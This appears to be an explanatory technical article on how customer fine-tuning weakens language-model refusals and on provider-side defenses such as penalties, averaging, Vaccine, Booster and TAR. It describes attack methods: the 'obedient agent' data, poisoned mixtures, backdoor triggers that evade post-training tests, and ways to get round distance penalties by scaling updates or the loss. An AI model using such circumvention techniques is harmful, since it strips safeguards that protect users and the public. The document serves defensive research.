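# Constraining customer fine-tuning so that a language model stays safe

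## Customer fine-tuning and why it weakens refusals

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing machine-learning model on a smaller set of examples to make it better at a particular job. A company that hosts a large language model can sell this as a service. The customer supplies examples, the company trains the model on its own machines, and the customer then sends prompts to a private version of the model. The company usually starts from an aligned model, one that has had safety training and refuses requests for things like malware or help with fraud. Customer training can weaken those refusals, sometimes even when the customer's data contain nothing harmful. This weakening is called harmful fine-tuning, whether or not the customer intends it.

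To keep the customized model close to the aligned one, the company running the training can add a term to the training loss, alter individual training steps, or edit the finished model. These changes are called training-stage constraints. An alignment-stage defense hardens the model before any customer data arrive.

In January 2024, Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI listed OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon as companies that offered customer fine-tuning or had announced it. OpenAI has since begun to phase out its service, announcing in May 2026 that it would end self-serve creation of fine-tuning jobs on January 6, 2027. Customers can keep using models they have already trained until OpenAI retires the underlying base models.

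### One job, from upload to hosted model

*Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, a survey by Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), describes a two-stage pipeline. The provider first trains the model on alignment data, a set of harmful requests paired with refusals, and then trains the aligned model on whatever the customer has uploaded.

Fine-tuning takes little work from the customer. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for developers, requires a text file with one example per line, each containing a user's message and the reply the customer wants. The file must have at least ten examples, and the guide recommends starting with 50. The customer names a base model and starts the job, which takes minutes or hours. The finished job includes a record of its settings: the number of epochs (passes through the file), the batch size (examples per step) and a multiplier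 on the learning rate (the size of each step). It also includes an identifier, to which the customer sends prompts from then on. The weights, the billions of numbers that determine the model's behavior, stay with the provider. This is the main difference from open weights, which an outsider can train in any way.

During the job, the provider's software adjusts the weights to make the customer's replies more probable. Write $s_i$ for the system prompt (the standing instructions) of example $i$, $u_i$ for the user's message, $a_i$ for the wanted reply and $w$ for the weights. The training loss is then

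$$L_{\text{cust}}(w) = -\sum_i \log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i; w).$$

This is the cross-entropy loss. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the wanted token has probability 0.5, it adds 0.69 to the loss; at probability 0.99 it adds 0.01. A gradient step lowers the loss a little. The software computes the gradient, which is the direction in weight space in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction:

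$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \nabla L_{\text{cust}}(w),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Common optimizers such as AdamW rescale the step, using a running record of earlier gradients.

This loss does not measure refusals. If the customer wants a model that labels sentences as positive or negative, the loss falls as the labels improve, whatever the model does when somebody asks it for a phishing email. Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla (2025) observe in *SafeTuneBed* that a provider that does not repeat its safety training after each job implicitly assumes that the refusals will survive. The survey by Huang and colleagues gives two reasons why providers do not usually repeat it: doing so for every customer is expensive, and it could undo the customization that the customer paid for.

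Many services, and most of the research, train only a small part of the model, by a method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed leaving each original weight matrix $W_0$ frozen and adding to it the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA.$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d$ by $r$ and $A$ is $r$ by $k$, where the rank $r$ is a small number. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. $B$ starts as all zeros, so training begins from the original model.

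A 4096 by 4096 matrix holds 16,777,216 weights, but LoRA at rank 8 trains only 65,536 numbers, or 1/256 as many. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), which builds on LoRA, gives this count as the rank times the sum of the two dimensions, here 8 × (4096 + 4096). For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the file stored for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. The provider can keep one copy of the aligned model in memory and swap customers' updates in and out, or add an update permanently to the weights so that answers take no longer to compute.

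A low-rank update can still weaken refusals, because rank limits the form of the change but not its size or direction. In the experiments in *Lisa*, described below, LoRA updates of rank 8 removed much of a model's safety training.

### Two ways of losing refusals

Several groups reported in 2023 that customer training could remove safety behavior. In the best-known demonstration, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service and Meta's open model Llama-2-7b-Chat on their own machines. They gathered 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories of use that the two companies prohibit, and had GPT-4 grade each of the models' answers from 1 to 5. Their harmfulness rate is the share of answers with the worst grade.

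| Customer data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before → after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples, 5 epochs | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 10 "obedient agent" examples, 10 epochs | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca (general instructions), 1 epoch | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (general instructions), 1 epoch | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The starting values differ from row to row because each dataset came with its own system prompt. Both models are now old, so the percentages don't predict how a current system would perform, but the experiment established that fine-tuning can weaken refusals.

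The first row shows that ten harmful examples are enough to weaken refusals. Training on them in a single batch for five epochs takes only five gradient steps on Llama, and the job on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than 20 cents. The loss function partly explains why so little data is enough. Cross-entropy pushes up the model's score for a target token in proportion to one minus that token's probability. An aligned model gives a very low probability to a compliant opening such as "Sure, here is how", so the push there is close to its maximum, while a token that already has a high probability gets almost none. The examples also teach compliance in general, not only with the uploaded requests. In experiments that Huang and colleagues collect in their survey, training on harmful examples lowered the loss on other harmful answers that were not in the training data.

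For the second row, Qi and colleagues wrote ten conversations in which the assistant calls itself an "absolutely obedient agent" and cheerfully carries out innocuous requests. None of the examples contained anything toxic, and none of the moderation tools they tried flagged any. Filtering works better against openly harmful text, at least in principle. GPT-4 caught all 100 explicitly harmful examples in a larger version of the attack, although OpenAI's own filter for uploaded data had let every one through. Filters alone would still not stop the obedient-agent attack or prevent the results in the last two rows of the table, where there was nothing to filter.

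Those rows concern the second way of losing refusals. Alpaca and Dolly consist of ordinary instructions with helpful answers, and people use them to make models more useful. But many of the weights that produce a summary also help produce a refusal, so a gradient step that improves summaries can disrupt refusals. If the customer's file contains no refusals, nothing in the loss corrects this. Qi and colleagues offered two explanations without deciding between them. One is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses an earlier skill while learning a new one. The other is a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness, since a dataset in which the assistant always complies mildly trains the model to comply. They also found that larger learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse, which is consistent with the idea that refusals fail as the weights move further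 from their original values.

Harmless data do not always have this effect. In the survey's experiments, Huang and colleagues trained a model on SST2, a dataset of sentences labeled positive or negative, and its tendency to give harmful answers hardly changed. They had chosen a low learning rate partly to get this result. SST2's one-word answers are also much less like compliance than Alpaca's long, obliging ones. This may matter as much as the learning rate, but the two sets of experiments differ in too many ways to tell.

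### Harmful score and task accuracy

Researchers usually study this problem by replacing a fixed share of a harmless task's training examples with harmful ones and training an aligned model on the mixture. The share of harmful examples is called the poison ratio. After training, researchers report the model's accuracy on the harmless task and its harmful score, which is the percentage of its answers to harmful test requests that a judge model marks unsafe.

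In *Lisa*, a paper that proposes alternating between customer data and alignment data during training, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of a small poison ratio. They aligned the version of Llama-2-7B without chat training on 10,000 examples from BeaverTails, a public collection of harmful requests with safe and unsafe answers. They then fine-tuned it as a customer would, on 5,000 examples built around SST2. When all 5,000 were clean, the trained model had a harmful score of 34.6 on 1,000 unseen requests and labeled 95.30% of the test sentences correctly. When 250 of the examples (5%) were harmful, the harmful score was 49.1 and the accuracy was still 95.30%.

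Huang and colleagues write that the harmful score rises by more than 15 points with or without prior alignment, but their results table shows a rise of 14.5 points for the aligned model and 30.8 for one that had no safety training. Most of the increase occurs at low poison ratios. At a ratio of 30%, the aligned model's harmful score had risen only a little further, to 53.6, and its accuracy on the intended task was still 95.30%. A customer or provider who tested the model only on that task would not notice the damage.

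A low harmful score doesn't prove that a model refuses harmful requests. In the same table, the model that never had safety training scored 24.1 after training on clean data, better than the aligned model's 34.6. This is probably because a model trained only on one-word labels gives many replies that are too short or irrelevant for the judge to call unsafe.

Scores from different papers can't be compared directly either. Some papers report an attack success rate (ASR) instead. Hossain and colleagues count every answer without a refusal keyword as a successful attack, even if it is harmless rambling. They also report an average grade from 1 to 5. The 34.6 in the Lisa experiments and the 0.3% that Qi and colleagues found for Llama-2-7b-Chat come from different judges, different test requests and differently trained models, so the gap between them is very weak evidence of which model is safer.

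### The provider's problem as a constrained optimization

The provider wants the customized model to refuse harmful requests after training, and it wants the customer to get about the same performance as without any defense. The survey by Huang and colleagues calls these two goals resistance and stability. Put together, they make a constrained optimization problem:

$$\min_w \; L_{\text{cust}}(w) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_{\text{safe}}(w) \le \tau.$$

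Here $L_{\text{safe}}$ is the safety loss, which in the simplest case is the same cross-entropy formula applied to the alignment data. It is low when the model gives refusals a high probability. The provider chooses the limit $\tau$. The constraint has no effect if $\tau$ is too loose, and if $\tau$ is too tight, no weights can satisfy the constraint and still do the customer's task well.

Solving the problem exactly for a model with billions of weights is impractical, so most methods approximate it. A common approximation moves the constraint into the loss and minimizes $L_{\text{cust}}(w) + \lambda L_{\text{safe}}(w)$, where a larger $\lambda$ gives safety more weight. This penalty discourages a high safety loss but sets no limit on it. Mixing refusals into the customer's file is a crude way to add such a penalty. When Qi and colleagues added 100 safety examples to 100 harmful ones, the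 harmfulness rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo after training fell from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the model's original 1.8%. With the Alpaca dataset, 1,000 safety examples lowered the rate only from 31.8% to 22.1%.

There is a further difficulty, which a better optimizer would not remove. Alignment data are a sample. A model can keep its loss low on the requests in the sample and still comply with a kind of request that the provider never thought to include. This is the argument for keeping the trained model near the aligned one, whose refusals presumably extend beyond any list that the provider could write down. The safety limit then gives way to, or works alongside, a limit on distance,

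$$D(w, w_0) \le \delta,$$

with $w_0$ for the weights of the aligned model. The price is that the customer's task requires some movement too.

The effect of limiting $D$ depends on what it measures. The most direct choice is the distance between the two models' weights, which requires no data and treats every direction of change alike. A provider can instead compare the models' outputs, usually with the KL divergence, which measures how far one model's output probabilities are from the other's. This gives training more freedom, because two models with quite different weights may give nearly the same answers, but it controls behavior only on the prompts used for the comparison. The provider can also compare activations, the intermediate values a model computes before it answers. In the survey's experiments, Huang and colleagues tracked how far the activations had moved on the alignment data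 and found that the movement grew with the poison ratio, as did the harmful score. Finally, the provider can limit weight changes along the directions that it believes refusals depend on and leave the other directions free.

Limiting the total distance the weights move and limiting movement in a particular direction can have opposite effects on the same update. Suppose a model had just two weights and its refusals depended only on the first. Moving the second weight by 3 would leave refusals unchanged, while moving the first by 0.5 may break them. A limit of 1 on total distance would block the harmless update and allow the damaging one. Constraining only the first weight would block the damaging update and allow the harmless one, provided someone had correctly identified which weight refusals depend on.

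## Who runs the training: hosted fine-tuning compared with open weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can train them. Researchers call training them to remove safeguards open-weight tampering. Hosted fine-tuning can also produce a model that answers harmful requests, but the customer controls much less of the training than someone who has the weights.

In their survey, Huang and colleagues define a threat model (what an attacker can and cannot do) for hosted fine-tuning. The customer chooses the contents of the training file. The provider controls the training algorithm and its settings, can filter or modify the file, and decides whether to deploy the result. For open weights, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, assume an attacker who has unrestricted access to the weights and is limited only by a computing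 budget, such as 500 fine-tuning steps. They exclude attackers whose budget is a significant fraction of the original training budget, since such an attacker could train a new model without safeguards.

| | Hosted fine-tuning | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the loss and the optimizer? | The provider | Whoever holds the weights |
| Who chooses the learning rate and number of steps? | The provider, or the customer within the provider's limits | Whoever holds the weights |
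| Who sees the training data? | The customer and the provider | Only the person training |
| Can the developer test the result before use? | Yes, every finished model | No, only the version it releases |
| Can the developer filter prompts and answers? | Yes | No |
| Can the developer withdraw access? | Yes | No, copies remain in circulation |

The filtering row covers safeguards outside the model. A malicious user who runs an open-weight model directly can skip any control on its inputs and outputs, as Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*.

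Motives can also differ between hosted fine-tuning and open weights. The survey describes some hosted customers who upload harmful examples by accident, which it describes as more common, and others who do so to frame the provider. In the second case, the provider may be legally liable for the harmful answers because they come from its own servers. Someone who tampers with open weights usually just wants the harmful model.

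### Why a penalty binds only the hosted customer

Suppose the provider adds a proximal term to the loss, a penalty proportional to the squared distance from the aligned weights $w_0$. Each training step then becomes

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\left(\nabla L_{\text{cust}}(w) + \lambda\,(w - w_0)\right).$$

The customer's file affects the first gradient. The second gradient depends only on the current weights, the aligned weights and $\lambda$, all of which the provider holds.

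Suppose a model has a single weight $w$ that starts at 0, and the customer's loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(w-3)^2$, which is lowest at 3. Adding the penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}w^2$ moves the minimum to $3/(1+\lambda)$, so with $\lambda = 9$ the weight ends at 0.3. The customer cannot remove the penalty but can offset it by uploading data that put the minimum of their own loss farther from 0. If that minimum were at 30, the weight would end at 3 despite the penalty.

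Someone who holds the weights can run the same program with $\lambda = 0$, and the weight goes to 3. A penalty the developer used before release doesn't prevent this, because it is part of the training program and doesn't make the weights harder to change later. Unconstrained training that starts at 0.3 still ends at 3. Projecting an update, correcting a gradient and editing a finished model have the same limitation.

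The developer of an open-weight model has to apply any defenses before release. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that grew out of SafeTuneBed, sorts defenses by the stage at which they intervene. Defenses during or after fine-tuning require control over that process, so only alignment-stage defenses are available for open weights. A hosted provider can use defenses at all three stages.

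### Vaccine, Booster and TAR

Three methods from 2024 build resistance into the weights. The first two, from the same group as the survey and Lisa, are meant for fine-tuning services, and the third is meant for open weights.

Huang, Hu and Liu (2024), in *Vaccine*, try to counter the drift in activations that harmful training causes. They train the model to keep refusing when something disturbs its activations:

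$$\min_w \max_{\|\epsilon\| \le \rho} L_{\text{safe}}(w, \epsilon).$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a disturbance added to the output of every layer, and $\rho$ limits its size. In each step, the first pass through the model finds the disturbance that raises the safety loss most, and the second updates the weights with that disturbance applied. The method cut the harmful score by up to 9.8% compared with ordinary safety training.

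Vaccine uses only refusals. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, also use a set of harmful requests with harmful answers. With $h(w)$ for the loss on that set, they minimize

$$L_{\text{safe}}(w) + \lambda\left(h(w) - h\!\left(w - \alpha\frac{\nabla h(w)}{\|\nabla h(w)\|}\right)\right).$$

The bracket measures how much one simulated step of harmful training, of length $\alpha$, would reduce the harmful loss. Making it small should slow the model's learning from real harmful examples. The step length needs careful tuning, because raising $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the harmful score after customer training from 8.3 to 72.4, far worse than the 31.8 scored with no simulated step.

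TAR, the method of Tamirisa and colleagues, simulates longer attacks. In each round the developer's software samples several fine-tuning attacks, runs them for a number of steps, and measures how unsafe the attacked models have become. It then adjusts the original weights to make the outcome safer:

$$\min_w \; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\left[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(w))\right] + \lambda_{\text{retain}} L_{\text{retain}}(w).$$

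The second term preserves ordinary abilities. The choice of $L_{\text{TR}}$ mattered a lot. When Tamirisa and colleagues maximized the attacker's loss on hazardous knowledge, the loss rose sharply for the first few attack steps and then fell again. Rewarding uncertain predictions, by maximizing their entropy, eventually held up throughout the simulated attack. They tested TAR against up to 26 attacks and reported resistance to hundreds of fine-tuning steps.

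The main argument for using these three methods in a hosted service is that they add compute to alignment but none to later jobs. In the Booster experiments, alignment took 1.86 hours instead of 0.54, and each customer job took 0.10 hours either way. Huang and colleagues contrast this with training-stage methods like Lisa, which add work to every job. The difference they measured is smaller than this contrast implies. Lisa's jobs also took 0.10 hours, and the only visible increase was in memory, at 45.35 gigabytes instead of 40.01.

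### How the built-in defenses have fared

The Booster paper already contains signs of trouble. Huang and colleagues varied the size of the customer's file while keeping the poison ratio at 10%, with SST2, the sentence-labeling dataset, as the harmless task and Llama-2-7B as the model. These are the harmful scores after customer training:

| Safety method | 500 examples | 1,000 examples | 2,500 examples |
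|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 13.6 | 33.7 | 75.3 |
| Vaccine | 4.5 | 28.3 | 73.8 |
| Booster | 3.8 | 8.3 | 50.9 |
| Lisa | 10.6 | 23.7 | 51.5 |

Vaccine helped with the smallest file and did almost nothing with the largest. Every job ran for 20 epochs in batches of ten, so the largest file took 5,000 training steps and the smallest took 1,000. A hosted customer who cannot set the number of steps can still raise it by uploading more data, unless the provider fixes the total. However, changing the customer's training does not guarantee a better defense, since Lisa (last row) does so and still did no better than Booster on the largest file.

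Outside tests have been harsher. In *TamperBench*, Hossain and colleagues rebuilt seven alignment-stage defenses on three models with about 8 billion weights each. For each combination of model and attack, they ran 40 trials to search over the attack's settings. They used StrongREJECT, an automated grader, to score answers from 0 to 1 on how fully and convincingly they complied with a harmful request. From each search they kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by no more than 10%. Without this limit, a search can pick models that comply with everything but are too damaged to be of much use.

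With Booster, the average harmfulness score after malicious attacks stayed within 0.04 of the undefended model's on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. TAR lowered the score from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. The benchmark included T-Vaccine but not Vaccine itself. Liu and colleagues (2024) introduced T-Vaccine in *Targeted Vaccine* to save memory by perturbing only some of the layers. On the Llama models, T-Vaccine reduced MMLU-Pro accuracy from at least 0.38 to below 0.10, and harmfulness after the attacks still averaged at least 0.70.

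A version of TAR that its developers trained and released did somewhat better, lowering the worst score across all attacks by 0.12. But its MMLU-Pro accuracy before any attack was about 0.18, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Most of that gap came from wrong answers, though some came from answers in the wrong format.

The learning rate explains part of the difference between these results and the original claims. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tried to restore biosecurity knowledge that various defenses had suppressed in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Against TAR, training with a learning rate of 0.000001 raised accuracy on a multiple-choice test only from 0.290 to 0.307 in 510 steps. Training at five times that rate raised it to 0.609 in about 126 steps. The test measures knowledge, not refusals. An attacker who controls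 the learning rate can try both values and keep the better one, but a hosted customer can do this only if the provider allows it.

Rosati and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to doubt this kind of defense. They treat resistance to fine-tuning as slowing training down. Where the loss curves more sharply, gradient descent has to take smaller steps. On a well-behaved loss, the number of steps the best gradient-only method needs to guarantee convergence grows with the square root of the curvature, so 100 times the curvature means roughly ten times as many steps. Their own defense, SpecDef, enlarges selected weight matrices along certain directions and inserts layers that cancel the effect on the model's outputs. But they prove that an attacker who knows enough about a defense in this broad class can restore fast training by making the model larger, with overhead that grows only linearly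 with model size. A hosted customer who supplies only data cannot do this, because they cannot add layers to the provider's model.

Alignment-stage defenses can still be useful to a provider. Hossain and colleagues also ran a weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data, and tuned the defenses against it. Booster then lowered the score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama-3-8B. The poison ratio is realistic for a hosted job, but the training is short compared with the 2,000 steps of the standard job in the Booster experiments. *Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026), which combines changes at both stages, notes that a defense fixed before the data arrive may not cope with many steps or a large learning rate.

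### Mixed cases

Many real arrangements fall between the two columns of the comparison.

The mildest departure from full provider control is a service that lets customers choose some training settings. Qi and colleagues set the number of epochs when they attacked GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service, so the survey's assumption that customers have no control over settings does not hold for at least some services. This is a serious problem for a provider that relies on an alignment-stage defense, because TAR's result depended heavily on the learning rate. A penalty is less sensitive to these settings. In the one-weight example, the lowest point stays at 0.3 whatever the learning rate, as long as the steps are small enough for training to settle. More epochs bring the weight closer to 0.3 but not past it. The provider can also restrict the settings to a range in which it has tested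 its constraint.

The provider gives up more control when the customer can download the LoRA update $BA$. It can still constrain the training and test the model before handing over the update, but afterward it can neither filter the model's answers nor withdraw access. The update is of little use without the original weights $W_0$, but if $W_0$ is public, the customer can add the update to a private copy and continue training with no penalty. The customer can also get around a distance limit without any training, because using $W_0 + 3BA$ in place of $W_0 + BA$ triples the distance from the original weights.

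A service can also let customers write the training loop themselves and send commands to the provider's machines, such as "compute the gradient of this loss" and "take a step." The provider executes every step, so it can still add a penalty or reject an update. But a customer who defines the loss can multiply it by 100, which weakens the penalty relative to the loss as much as dividing $\lambda$ by 100 would. In the one-weight example, the resting point moves from 0.3 to about 2.75. Scaling the loss doesn't get around a hard limit, because the provider's software measures the distance from $w_0$ after each step and moves the weights back to the boundary if they have gone too far. Customers can also compute the loss on examples and rewards that the provider never sees in readable form, which makes data screening harder.

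Finally, the provider may be hosting a model that anyone can download. A constraint on fine-tuning then protects only the provider's own service, because a determined attacker can get the weights elsewhere. *TamperBench* suggests that the attacker would succeed. For each of the 21 open-weight models in its main comparison, at least one attack reached a StrongREJECT score above 0.74 while keeping the model's loss of ability within the benchmark's limit. The constraint therefore does little to reduce the total supply of harmful models, but it can still help customers who weaken refusals by accident, the people who use those customers' products, and the provider, which is responsible for what its servers produce.

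### Data screening and tests after training

A hosted provider has several chances to stop a harmful model. It can screen the customer's file before training, constrain the training, test the finished model, filter prompts and answers while the model is in use, and shut the model down.

Screening takes little compute compared with training and can catch openly harmful examples, but no one in this literature proposes relying on it alone. Huang and colleagues call it "almost impossible" to find and remove all the harmful data, and their later work on Booster assumes that the harmful and harmless examples in a file can't be separated. Screening also doesn't address harmless files that weaken refusals, such as Alpaca. Some attackers design data to pass moderation. Hossain and colleagues describe hiding a harmful behavior behind a backdoor (a trigger phrase that activates it) and mixing a small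 proportion of harmful examples into an ordinary dataset.

A training-stage constraint doesn't require anyone to identify the harmful examples. A proximal term pulls the weights back toward the aligned model whichever example moved them. This helps against harmful data that passes the filter, but it also limits some of the learning the customer paid for. Screening complements the constraint by removing harmful examples it would otherwise have to counter, so a looser constraint may be enough.

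Tests after training can catch what gets past both. The provider sends harmful requests to the finished model and withholds it if too many answers are unsafe. But a model with a backdoor may refuse every test request and still comply with harmful requests that contain a trigger phrase. The provider can't test for a phrase it doesn't know, so it still needs filters on live traffic and the ability to withdraw the model.

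### Commercial services in late 2026

OpenAI launched self-serve fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 in August 2023 and later reported that thousands of organizations had used it to train hundreds of thousands of models. According to its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI is closing the service in three stages. On May 7, 2026, it closed the service to organizations that had never fine-tuned a model. On July 2, it stopped accepting new jobs from those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers have until January 2027.

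OpenAI plans to remove fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini on October 23, 2026. After that, nobody outside the company will be able to repeat Qi and colleagues' GPT-3.5 Turbo experiments on the system they attacked.

Some hosted fine-tuning has moved to Microsoft. In early 2026 Microsoft announced that from April its Foundry platform would be the only provider of fine-tuning for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and invited OpenAI's customers to bring over their training data and existing code. It said that training on GPT-4o would end no earlier than the end of September 2026 and that deployed versions would be retired on March 31, 2027. Mistral, a French developer, also documents a fine-tuning service.

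Customers can't tell from a job's settings whether a provider applies a training-stage constraint, because a penalty or a projection could operate without changing any setting in, for example, OpenAI's job record. A customer might notice that the training loss levels off higher than expected, but unsuitable data or a low learning rate could also cause that. The published evidence for Vaccine, Booster and Lisa comes from simulated services, in which researchers act as both customer and provider, using open models such as Llama-2-7B.

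## Penalizing distance between weights

The easiest way for a provider to keep a customized model's weights near those of the aligned model is to lower the learning rate or train for fewer steps, neither of which requires adding a term to the loss. With AdamW, a training step usually changes each weight by no more than about the learning rate, so 1,000 steps at a rate of 0.00002 can move a weight by roughly 0.02 at most.

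Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, argue that poor training settings cause much of the damage that other researchers attribute to harmless data. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly and Alpaca, the general-instruction datasets that Qi and colleagues had used, and searched for better settings by varying the learning rate, batch size, number of epochs and gradient accumulation (adding up the gradients of several batches before taking a step). They measured safety by attack success rate (ASR), the percentage of answers to 520 harmful requests that contain no phrase from a list of refusals. They measured usefulness with MT-Bench, using GPT-4o to grade answers from 1 to 10.

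| Training method | ASR, Dolly | MT-Bench, Dolly | ASR, Alpaca | MT-Bench, Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.96 | 4.46 | 18.46 | 4.98 |
| Best settings found | 4.62 | 4.89 | 8.08 | 4.67 |
| Weight averaging | 2.70 | 4.33 | 3.08 | 5.38 |
| Penalty on squared distance | 14.42 | 3.81 | 18.46 | 4.13 |

Better settings cut the ASR by more than half on both datasets. Stopping early could not replace lowering the learning rate, because at 0.00005 the ASR was high early in training and stayed high. The gains were smaller on WildJailbreak, a set of prompts written to trick models into complying, where the ASR after training on Dolly fell only from 57.50 to 48.85. The model's score on harmless prompts from the same collection also fell, from 80.48 to 74.76. The keyword list is also crude, because it counts any answer containing "Hello!" as safe.

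None of this training data contained harmful examples. In the Lisa experiments, Huang and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00001, half of Kim and colleagues' default, and 5% harmful data still raised the harmful score by 14.5 points. Harmless data can also be unusually damaging. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) describes training on harmless examples selected because they weaken refusals. Harmfulness rose with the learning rate and levelled off above 0.00005, so a low rate helped there too. But harmfulness peaked at batch sizes between 10 and 20, so a slightly larger batch is not always safer.

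### Averaging the weights

A provider can also average the weights over the course of training and deploy the average. The usual method is an exponential moving average (EMA):

$$\bar w_t = \beta\,\bar w_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,w_t,$$

where $w_t$ is the result of ordinary training after $t$ steps and $\bar w_t$ is the average. Old weights hold the average back. Block and Zhang (2025), in *EMA Without the Lag*, treat this lag as a defect and propose a correction for it. For safety the lag may be useful, since the oldest weights in the average are those of the aligned model.

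$\beta$ determines how long the aligned weights remain in the average, because their share after $t$ steps is $\beta^t$. *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* (2023), which is not about safety, recommends 0.9999. If $\beta$ stays at that value, the share is still about 90% after 1,000 steps. Kim and colleagues give 0.1 when describing their setup and 0.25 as the best value in a later comparison. At 0.25, the aligned weights make up only 0.1% of the average after five steps, so the formula as printed cannot preserve them through a fine-tuning job of normal length.

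Their results are nonetheless much better than those of ordinary fine-tuning. The code may do something different from the formula, such as mixing the original weights back in at every step. That would fit their finding that raising $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.4 lowered the ASR from 10.19 to 0 and usefulness from 4.00 to 3.29. Mixing in the original weights would also make the method closely related to a distance penalty. A provider should reproduce the result before relying on it.

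Averaging once, after training, is easier to interpret. Kim and colleagues mixed the trained weights with the original ones and found that the attack success rate fell as they raised the share of original weights to one half, while usefulness stayed relatively steady. For a LoRA update, an equal mix means deploying $W_0 + \tfrac{1}{2}BA$. The provider can test several mixing ratios on a finished model without retraining it.

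### A fixed anchor

The proximal term from the earlier one-weight example acts throughout training. With it, the provider minimizes

$$L_{\text{cust}}(w) + \frac{\rho}{2}\,\|w - w_0\|^2,$$

where $\rho$ sets the strength, as $\lambda$ did in that example. The aligned model is a fixed anchor, because it stays the same however long training lasts. Unlike a low learning rate, the penalty changes where training ends up as well as how fast it gets there.

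Many training programs already apply weight decay, which shrinks the trained parameters toward zero. In ordinary training, this pulls the weights away from the aligned model's values $w_0$ and toward zero. With LoRA, only $A$ and $B$ are trained, and the difference $w - w_0$ is the update $BA$. Shrinking $A$ and $B$ shrinks this update, so weight decay weakly pulls the weights toward the fixed point $w_0$.

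The published tests of a fixed anchor are discouraging. In Kim and colleagues' comparison, the penalty lowered usefulness on both datasets, barely reduced the ASR on Dolly and had no effect on it for Alpaca. But the comparison used only one penalty strength, so it provides little evidence about others. A stronger penalty might have lowered the ASR while reducing usefulness further.

Huang and colleagues tested a fixed anchor as a baseline for Lisa, using SST2 sentence labeling as the customer's task. At a poison ratio of 10%, the harmful score was 41.8, compared with 51.6 for ordinary fine-tuning, but accuracy was only 11.58%. Guessing between the two labels would give about 50%, so the model was probably often giving neither. The penalty kept the model from learning the task, and the harmful score still rose well above the aligned model's 33.9.

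### Weighting the penalty by importance

The plain penalty charges the same price for moving any weight. A provider can instead charge more for the weights that matter most to refusals:

$$L_{\text{cust}}(w) + \frac{\rho}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(w_i - w_{0,i})^2.$$

Here $F_i$ estimates the importance of weight $i$. It is usually the average squared gradient of a loss with respect to that weight, which is an entry of the Fisher information matrix. If the gradient is often large, small changes to the weight affect the loss a lot. The idea comes from elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a 2017 method by Kirkpatrick and colleagues to stop neural networks from forgetting earlier tasks. Huang and colleagues call their fixed-anchor baseline EWC, but the penalty they describe has no importance weights.

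*AlignGuard-LoRA* (Das, Borah and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to fine-tuning aligned models. It gives an example with two directions whose importance values are 9 and 1, so the penalty for moving by $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ along them is $9\Delta_1^2 + \Delta_2^2$. Moving by 1 in the first, more sensitive direction adds the same penalty as moving by 3 in the second.

Giving one weight nine times the importance of another may still not penalize harmful changes enough. In the two-weight model described earlier, moving the first weight by 0.5 broke refusals, while moving the second by 3 did no harm. With importance values of 9 and 1, the penalty is 2.25 for the damaging update and 9 for the harmless one. The damaging update gets the larger penalty only if the first weight's importance is more than 36 times the second's.

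The estimate also has to measure how much each direction matters to alignment. Das and colleagues compute their Fisher matrix from the loss on the customer's task, then label the most sensitive directions "alignment-critical." But a direction that strongly affects how a model labels sentences can have very little effect on whether it refuses. They do report that movement along these directions reduced refusals on DriftCheck, their set of 5,000 safe and 5,000 unsafe prompts. Gradients on alignment data would give a more direct estimate, but safety training drives the loss on those data close to zero, so the gradients become small and the estimate may be noisy.

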